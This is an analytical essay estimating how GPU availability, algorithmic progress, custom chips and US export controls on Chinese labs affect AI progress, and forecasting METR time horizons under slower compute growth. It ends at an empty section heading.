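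In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy directly compared old and new hardware by retraining a small network from 1989. Yann LeCun's group had built the network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, and training it had taken three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop CPU, roughly 3,000 times as fast. That is 11.5 doublings in 33 years, or g = 0.35 doublings per year, which gives a delay of 9.5 years for S = 10 and 16 years for S = 50.

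This probably understates how much CPUs had improved, because the laptop was a thin model without a fan and the program trained on one image at a time, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. Karpathy also tried an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and found it slower than the laptop, most likely because the 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 weights. So S also depends on the size of the network, and a GPU helped greatly with AlexNet, which had 60 million weights.

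### Adding better methods

A lab waiting for cheaper hardware would also have benefited from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this progress at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer image networks until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) each one needed.

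GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. On average, the computation needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency doubled 0.75 times a year. The gains from cheaper hardware and better methods multiply, so their doubling rates add, giving g = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The delay falls to 2.7 years for S = 10 and 4.5 years for S = 50.

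The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long the Toronto team trained AlexNet. They ran 90 passes through the data, but the model had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. That would hardly change the delay, which becomes 2.8 years for S = 10.

The estimated delay depends more on the choice of statistical method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a model to ImageNet results and estimated that the computing requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. With hardware still improving at 0.5 doublings a year, the central estimate gives a delay of 1.8 years for S = 10, and the confidence interval gives a range of about 1 to 3.4 years.

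### Would the methods have improved without GPUs?

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so without GPUs they would almost certainly have improved their methods more slowly than all of these short delay estimates assume. EfficientNet, for example, came partly from an automated search for network designs, of the kind Dean had proposed. Hernandez and Brown also gave some of the credit to batch normalisation, which had made Baidu's shallow speech network worse but its deep one better.

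Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this growth had probably been important for sustaining the pace of progress. Much of that money presumably followed the success of AlexNet, so if AlexNet had come later, fewer people would have been looking for better methods in the meantime.

One way to allow for this is to count only a share of the measured algorithmic progress:

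| Share that happens without GPUs | g | Delay if S = 10 | Delay if S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Half | 0.88 | 3.8 years | 6.5 years |
| A quarter | 0.69 | 4.8 years | 8.2 years |
| None | 0.5 | 6.6 years | 11.3 years |

Nobody has measured what share of the progress in network design would have happened without GPUs. Zero seems too pessimistic, since researchers could have tried ideas such as sparser layers on small networks using CPUs.

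Recent work on language models gives a reason to choose a lower share. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. They defined the gain, f(C), so that if the old method uses computation C, the new one gets the same result with C/f(C). For most of the improvements they tested, f was roughly constant and small.

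The exception in their experiments was the change from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A calculation showed that a better balance between model size and the amount of training data also helped more at large scale.

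When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. These two changes made up 88% of the doublings in that gain. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency might have improved about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would provide.

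The 44-fold gain for images is still real. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level and showed that EfficientNet reaches it with a forty-fourth of the computation. They also found almost the same halving time, 17 months, at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50.

Such methods would have been harder to discover with less computing power, because researchers would have tested their ideas on smaller networks. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps at large scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. Some of the steps from AlexNet to EfficientNet might therefore have come much later.

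It is unclear how much weight this argument deserves. A 2026 issue of Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter found it plausible but called the extrapolation heroic, because it drew conclusions about 10²³ FLOP from experiments below 10¹⁸. The newsletter also suggested that much of what people call algorithmic progress in language models came from better training data. If better data also accounted for much of the progress in image recognition, more of that progress would have happened without GPUs, since labs can improve data without much hardware.

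### Spending more, or waiting longer

The formula so far assumes a lab with a fixed budget. If a sponsor multiplies the budget by B, the hardware has less to make up:

T = log₂(S/B)/g.

If S = 10, a sponsor who pays ten times as much removes the delay entirely. If S = 50, a factor of five remains, which takes 4.6 years to close with cheaper hardware alone, or 1.9 years with cheaper hardware and the full rate of algorithmic progress.

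Doing the same work on CPUs would not have required a large sum. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000, so ten to fifty times as much would have been $10,000 to $50,000. Many CPUs working together also lose time to coordination. If each did only about 15% of the work it could do alone, as in one of Google's tests, the $50,000 would rise to about $330,000, which is still only a third of the price of the cluster Google had already used for its face and cat experiment.

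Google therefore did not need cheaper hardware in 2012, and we cannot predict from hardware trends when its researchers would have tried AlexNet's design. The delays in the tables apply to a university group without a data centre, like the one that made the discovery.

Up to a point, a lab can wait longer instead of spending more. If it lets a six-day run take 60 days, it can train the same model on hardware one-tenth as fast. But the formula and Hernandez and Brown's measurements cover only the final training run. The Toronto group first had to find a design that worked, and at two months per run it could have tried only six designs a year on one machine.

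### Ideas and data

The formula also assumes that hardware was the last thing missing before the 2012 result. The basic ideas were ready well before then. In the 1980s, Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change. According to Understanding AI, it allowed LeCun to train networks deep enough for practical tasks such as reading handwriting. But the data arrived much later, with the first ImageNet contest in 2010.

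Some useful techniques were also new. After reproducing the 1989 network, Karpathy added modern methods one at a time to see how much they helped. The reproduction misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. A different way of measuring error and a newer training algorithm reduced this to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel reduced it to 43. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, and using a simpler kind of unit reduced it to 32. Training took almost four times as long, so on the Sun workstation it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three.

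Training on about seven times as many images also helped, reducing the errors to 54 with the old methods and 24 with the modern ones. Someone with today's knowledge could therefore have done far better in 1989 on the same computer, but Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going further would have required a bigger computer.

AlexNet used both altered training images and dropout, a method Hinton's group had published only in the summer of 2012. This limits how much earlier faster chips could have brought the result, because in 2005 the Toronto group would have had neither dropout nor a million labelled photographs.

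It has less effect on how much later the result would have come without GPUs, unless the group had more computing power than it needed, and the group did have slightly more. A version of AlexNet small enough for one card would probably still have won the contest, with about half as many GPU-days of training. Halving the requirement shortens the wait by one doubling, which is two years at g = 0.5 doublings per year and ten months at g = 1.25.

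### Chips that could have replaced GPUs

Without GPUs, researchers might have moved from CPUs to custom chips. Google began designing its own chip, the TPU, in 2013 and had it running in its data centres within 15 months. Numbers flow through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers at the core of the chip, so it rarely has to go back to memory. Jouppi and colleagues reported that it ran trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and CPU Google used at the time.

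This first TPU could not have trained AlexNet because it multiplied 8-bit integers, which are too imprecise for training. But by December 2017, Google was training image networks on a later TPU. That suggests a company starting in 2013 could have had a training chip in about four years, or perhaps sooner if it had no GPUs to use instead. The delays of ten years or more in the tables are therefore hard to believe, because a purpose-built chip would probably have arrived first.

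A company would have needed a reason to build a chip for neural networks. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) estimated that a next-generation chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Google built its chip because of the expected cost of running speech networks for voice search, and it had trained its first large speech networks on GPUs. Without GPUs, researchers would first have had to show on CPUs that neural networks worked. They probably could have done so in speech, since even Microsoft's one-layer network, small enough to train on a CPU, beat the older system.

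In an article for Computer Architecture Today, Reetuparna Das of the University of Michigan lists neural-network chips and machines built in the late 1980s and 1990s by Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and others. The Swiss machine MANTRA I had a grid of up to 40 by 40 processors that passed numbers along in much the same way as Google's TPU. Engineers knew how to build such hardware two decades before Google did. According to Hooker, this early hardware failed because each new version required expensive custom silicon and no consumer market existed to pay for it. GPUs avoided this problem because people bought them to play games.

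An unsigned post, *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?*, imagines a world in which artificial neural networks (ANNs) cannot run on GPUs. It puts the GPU's advantage at about tenfold and argues that networks on CPUs would still have been useful enough for companies to develop custom chips, though these would be "several years behind" today's. This is a guess with no supporting calculation, but it roughly agrees with the formula for S = 10.

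Custom chips caught up with GPUs once there was a market for them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100, compared with 2.3 times for NVIDIA's newer GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while the NVIDIA prices include NVIDIA's profit.

### The hardware lottery

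The formula assumes that without GPUs the same breakthrough would have happened, only later. Hooker's "hardware lottery" is a reason to doubt this. In such a lottery, a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example of an idea that lost is the deep neural network. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but the standard computers of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, and researchers did not widely accept deep networks until GPUs became available.

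Hooker calls this period the "lost decades" and writes that training networks with many layers on CPUs wasn't possible. That claim is too strong, given Google's work with CPUs in 2011. Dean's figure also suggests that the type of chip was only part of the problem. If networks needed 20 doublings of computing power after 1990, a chip 50 times as good as a CPU would have supplied fewer than six of them. Researchers with such a chip in 1990 would still have waited until about 2007 for the rest, even if computing power grew tenfold every four years. By this estimate, the lack of such a chip delayed the field by about seven years, not several decades.

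The hardware lottery also disadvantages ideas that don't suit GPUs. Hooker describes capsule networks, designed to overcome some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery double-edged for this reason. GPUs sped up progress after AlexNet by concentrating effort on methods that ran well on them, but they may be holding back others, such as models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage.

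Without GPUs, some of the researchers and money that went into convolutional networks after 2012 would have gone to methods that run well on CPUs. Support vector machines had won the two previous ImageNet contests, and their developers would have had several more years to improve them. One of these methods might have reached AlexNet's accuracy before convolutional networks did. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

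*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues in response to Hooker that researchers also influence which chips companies build. Google designed the TPU because neural networks were already working. If neural networks had shown enough promise on CPUs, companies would probably have built chips for them anyway, and a delay of several years is a reasonable estimate. If the networks had not shown that promise, the field might have moved on, and the delay could have been much longer than any hardware trend implies.

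## Labs with fewer GPUs: Chinese firms under US export controls, 2022–2026

AlexNet's delay without GPUs can only be calculated, because nobody took GPUs away from labs in 2012. In October 2022, however, the US government restricted exports of the fastest chips to Chinese firms, which created a natural experiment. The controls changed conditions for Chinese firms but not for their foreign competitors, so later differences between the two groups may be an effect of the controls. The comparison is imperfect because the rules kept changing, firms found ways around them, and Chinese labs were already behind when the controls began.

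### The rules and the chips

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. This stopped ordinary sales of NVIDIA's A100 and H100. NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly (400 gigabytes a second on the H800, against 900 on the H100). Chinese firms could buy these chips for a year, until a second rule removed the data-exchange threshold, so that slower data exchange no longer exempted a chip. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed.

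| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First US rule | Stops the A100 and H100; the A800 and H800 replace them |
| October 2023 | Second US rule | Stops the A800 and H800; the H20 replaces them |
| April 2025 | US halts H20 exports | Stops the H20 |
| July 2025 | US reverses the halt | Allows the H20 again |
| December 2025 | US announces that it will license the H200, a successor to the H100 | Allows the H200, case by case |
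| August 2026 | First deliveries under Chinese import licences | H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent |

The H20 halt lasted only three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The H200 was slower to arrive than the announcement suggested. In July 2026 the US export official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came a month later, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

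US records released in November listed approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Fast GPUs returned about eight months after the December announcement.

### DeepSeek's GPU-hours

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, has the same owner as the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls. The lab trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip that the second rule blocked. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" (December 2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training run, or about 57 days on that cluster, and puts the cost at $5.6 million. That cost excludes earlier research and trial runs.

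According to the report, V3 saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and doing most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers. Moving data between chips was a bottleneck, so the engineers reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors (15%) for communication. They would probably have needed to reserve some on H100s too, so the export rule doesn't account for the full 15%.

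Scaling run times gives a rough estimate of how the second rule would have affected a lab with no earlier stock. The H800's peak arithmetic speed is about 6.7 times the H20's. If both chips ran at the same share of their peak, a 57-day run on 2,048 H800s would have taken about 380 days on the same number of H20s. To finish in 57 days, a lab would have had to buy about 13,700 H20s. The H20 has fast memory and fast links between chips, so it might have run closer to its peak and finished sooner.

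DeepSeek had the H800s, and V3's final training run took only about a quarter of the 33 weeks between the V2 and V3 releases. Twice as many GPUs would have shortened that run by four weeks at most. It matters more whether they would also have shortened the earlier experiments, but the published GPU-hours don't show this.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. But he also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. Together these made a fourfold disadvantage unrelated to the number of chips, so a lab that closed the gap would gain as much as one that quadrupled its GPUs.

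### The delayed model

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after the authorities encouraged it to use them instead of NVIDIA's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. According to the newspaper, the training failure was the main reason the model missed a planned release in May, and labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected.

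DeepSeek did not release a model called R2, the expected name, in 2025. It released V3.1, which combined its chat and reasoning models, on 21 August 2025, V3.2 on 1 December and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The delay was about three months if V3.1 replaced the planned model, and about 11 months if V4 Pro did.

DeepSeek lost time porting its work to a new kind of chip, as Raina and colleagues had at Stanford in 2009, so even a firm figure for the delay would not measure the effect of a GPU shortage. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek switched partly because the Chinese government wanted it to. The US controls gave that government a reason to push for domestic chips, so they may have contributed to the delay, but the extent is unknown.

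DeepSeek has been more direct about what its models lack. In its V3.2 paper, it attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than the leading closed models. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, in which training compute barely grew from V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) to V3.1 eight months later (3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP). This is evidence that compute limited the model's quality, but weaker evidence about how long the research took.

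### Compute for experiments at other firms

Researchers at other Chinese firms have described a shortage of compute for testing ideas, as opposed to training final models or serving users. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that US labs had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute and used a lot of it for next-generation research. Lin said that meeting delivery commitments took up most of the Alibaba team's compute.

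Answering questions online in November 2025, staff at Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, wrote that they trained on H800s and had fewer GPUs than their US competitors. They declined to confirm a widely quoted training cost because a major part of the spending went on research and experiments, which are hard to quantify.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, sounded less worried. He told investors in May 2025 that the company had stockpiled enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. All these people had reasons to slant their answers, since a researcher may want a larger budget and an executive wants to reassure investors. None of them estimated how much sooner a particular project would have finished with more GPUs.

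### How far Chinese models trail

Recent measurements mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

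The lag is longer on other tests. In cybersecurity, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can depend more on the test than on the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index and puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute tested V4 Pro and another open model on cybersecurity and put them four to seven months behind, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* US government testers put DeepSeek's newest model, presumably V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Axios'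 *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Part of the disagreement may arise because developers can practise on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

### Why the lag is not the effect of the chips

Amazon can buy all the NVIDIA chips it can pay for, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed leaders when it came out on 1 December 2026. That was almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. A lag of several months is evidently normal for a company that isn't in the lead, with or without export controls.

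The compute used in the final training run also does not predict a model's score very well. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, yet the two scored about the same. Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert attributed R1 to DeepSeek's having turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies. He attributed Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, to good execution of known methods. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes that model's strength mainly to the skill and long experience of its developer, Z.ai. The US had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so it nominally had less access to American chips than most of its Chinese rivals.

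Chinese firms also reduced the effect of the controls in several ways:

- They stockpiled. The first rule left them a year in which to buy H800s, and DeepSeek used its H800s for V3 more than a year after sales had stopped.
- They rented GPUs abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on rented NVIDIA servers there.
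- They made training more efficient. Moonshot developed a way of connecting a network's layers that matched the usual design with 20% less training computation. Some of this algorithmic progress would have happened anyway, and some may have been a response to the shortage.
- They trained on rivals' outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had earlier written that V3's web data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not put them there on purpose.

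These responses make the lag shorter than it would have been if firms had done without the chips. But part of today's lag may be left over from the gap that existed before October 2022. A seven-month lag is therefore consistent with the controls having had a large effect or no effect.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

Chinese labs were probably far behind the leading labs before the export controls. In August 2022, two months before the first rule, Z.ai and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, trained on A100s, and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, then 26 months old, on many English benchmarks. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, by Raschka's count. By these measures, the gap narrowed by almost two years, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show that export controls caused the change.

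The obvious reply is that everyone was catching up, and a control group is meant to deal with this. Let L be the average lag, and compare Chinese labs with similar labs that could buy any chip:

effect = (L after − L before, Chinese labs) − (L after − L before, control labs).

A positive result means the export controls slowed Chinese labs. Meta is a possible comparison, since it also released open models and trailed the leader. It released OPT-175B, which it described as comparable to GPT-3, in May 2022.

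| | Before the controls | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | GLM-130B, 26 months | DeepSeek R1, 4 months | −22 months |
| Meta | OPT-175B, 23 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 2 months | −21 months |

The estimated effect is −1 month, which would mean the controls slightly helped Chinese labs. If DeepSeek's V3 is used instead of R1, which was released less than four weeks later, the Chinese lag after the controls becomes 9.8 months by the count in *How far behind is open-source AI?* The controls then appear to have delayed Chinese labs by four or five months. The estimate is no use as a measurement because its sign depends on which of these two models from the same lab is chosen.

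More releases would make the average steadier, but a credible study would also need models scored on one scale for several years before October 2022, and Epoch AI's series begins in 2023. It would also need comparison labs with similar staff and money that had been catching up at the same rate as the Chinese labs before the export controls. Mistral in France might be similar enough, but it started in 2023, so it has no record from before the controls.

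It would also need the GPU-hours each lab could use in each quarter, including those on rented and smuggled chips. The dates of the export rules are a poor substitute, because one chip can stay on sale for a year after a ban on a nearly identical one, and another can take eight months to arrive after it is approved.

Finally, American labs are a valid control group only if the export controls did not affect them, which may not be true. NVIDIA could sell American labs the chips it did not sell to China, which may have sped up the leaders and so widened the lag without slowing any Chinese lab. American progress also affects Chinese labs through distillation, because better American models give them better outputs to train on. Measuring the time each lab takes between its own milestones would be safer than measuring how far it trails the leaders, who are also advancing.

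### GPUs and citations

Two statistical studies compare published papers, which avoids the problem of dates and rules. One of them, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined several thousand papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total arithmetic speed correlated more strongly. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs.

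Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers on language processing. They measured each paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs in its largest reported setup multiplied by the chip's peak speed, and compared papers from the same year and on the same topic. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation ranking. Adding capability to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation between papers. The top fifth of papers by capability had 84% to 90% of the total capability but received 27% to 32% of the citations.

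The hardware data are incomplete, as only about one in six papers in the first study gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, and of those whose answers could be compared with their published papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out. Chen and colleagues had the reported equipment but not the hours it ran, so eight GPUs used for an afternoon's test count the same as eight used for three months of training. Neither study shows cause and effect, since well-known groups tend to have both more GPUs and more readers.

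Even with better hardware data, citations would not measure speed. A paper that took two months may receive as many citations as one that took a year. The percentile ranking is also relative. The median reported capability in the language-processing papers rose almost 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, and if that increase had made every group twice as fast, the average percentile would still be 50.

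Project length would be a more useful outcome. Respondents to the 2025 survey reported a median of 123 days, and most also gave their GPU-hours. Comparing project length and GPU-hours across similar projects would address the effect of hardware on timelines much more directly, although it would miss abandoned projects and most of the work that companies never publish.

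## OpenAI's computing plans: forecasting the delay from slower growth

OpenAI's computing power has grown exponentially since 2018, but the company projects slower growth from about 2028. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that this slowdown would delay one milestone in model capability by four years and another by seven. They compared OpenAI's planned future with one in which its compute keeps growing at the old rate. This method avoids the need to find a comparable lab, which made the effect of the export controls so hard to measure, but the estimates depend on a formula linking compute to progress.

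### Time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives the same tasks to people and models and times the people. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because models succeed more often at shorter tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

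### From compute to time horizon

Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, E the experimental compute (used for testing ideas) and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Capability depends on A × C, so a method that halves the compute a model needs is worth as much as twice the compute. If a 1% rise in training compute raises the time horizon by s percent, then growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A).
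2. Experiments improve the algorithms, and A rises at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A larger λ means that extra compute speeds up research more. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as methods improve.
3. Dividing by A makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ/A^β. When E grows steadily, this ratio settles down once its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
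4. If C and E both grow at the rate g, then growth of Y = s(1 + λ/β)g.

Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every 7.

Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Better algorithms lengthen it further. The multiplier that includes both effects, s(1 + λ/β), is about 0.9 with an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. This fits OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

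### Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the formula on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share the same algorithms but differ in size and training compute. If the formula is right, their time horizons should rise in a straight line with compute on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same in every family. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

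A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families and benchmarks. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between model size and data varied within the family. Replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have trained an equally good model corrected for this and raised the figure to 94.9%.

This supports the formula only modestly, because two families are a small sample and other theories would also predict a straight line. The line also seemed to flatten at the top. If large models gain less from extra compute, a slowdown would cause a longer delay than the main forecast implies.

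### The forecast

The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. After 2030, it assumes that compute grows at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if large models gain less from compute | 7 years |
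| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Suppose compute growth halves when the 50% horizon is two doublings short of a month and the 80% horizon is five doublings short. The 50% horizon then takes 28 months to reach a month instead of 14, a delay of 14 months, and the 80% horizon takes 70 months instead of 35, a delay of almost three years.

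Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain, which Epoch AI gave as an independent reason to expect slower growth. A lab can rent a few thousand GPUs within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, constructing a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

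The slowdown had not begun by 2026. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This fits the projections, in which growth stays close to the old rate until about 2028. But Epoch AI also noted in 2026 that the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year and that speeding up the build-out further would require dramatic economic changes.

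### Time horizons in 2026

Models improved much faster in 2026 than even the forecast without a slowdown had implied. In January the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already reached about 12 hours.

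In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The main forecast had put one-week tasks two years later than the old trend did, but they arrived earlier than the old trend predicted.

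OpenAI's compute did not grow nearly fast enough for the formula to account for the horizon's faster growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If OpenAI's horizon and compute grew at about the same rate, the company would have needed ten times as much compute each year. Epoch AI's figures show its research and development spending on compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. With cheaper hardware, the 2025 budget might buy 2.4 times as much compute as the year before, and the tripled budget of 2026 about four times as much.

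Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and the training program rewards its successes, may explain part of the difference. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. If labs got these gains by moving compute from other kinds of training, the speed-up will end when they have no more to move. Growth would then depend on total compute again, so the formula could be right about the 2030s even if it is wrong about 2026. AI tools may also have sped up the research itself, as METR concluded about Anthropic in November. Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out this second speed-up, which would not have to end.

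Measurement error is a less likely explanation. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

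Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth that Whitfill and colleagues matched to compute may therefore have been unusually easy to achieve. This can't explain the gains of 2026, which came well above 30 minutes.

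Faster progress shrinks the forecast delay for any milestone that models reach before compute growth slows. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, or two doublings from a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a month in mid-2027, give or take four months because its current level is uncertain. Compute would still be growing fast then, so the four-year delay would disappear. Even a one-year horizon would come in about mid-2028. The slowdown would mainly delay models' ability to do still longer tasks, or tasks that METR's measure doesn't represent well.

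Research may be full of such tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the 2026 pace and almost three years at the old one. If Naam is right, much of the progress on real research tasks would still be to come when compute growth slows.

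### How OpenAI divides its compute

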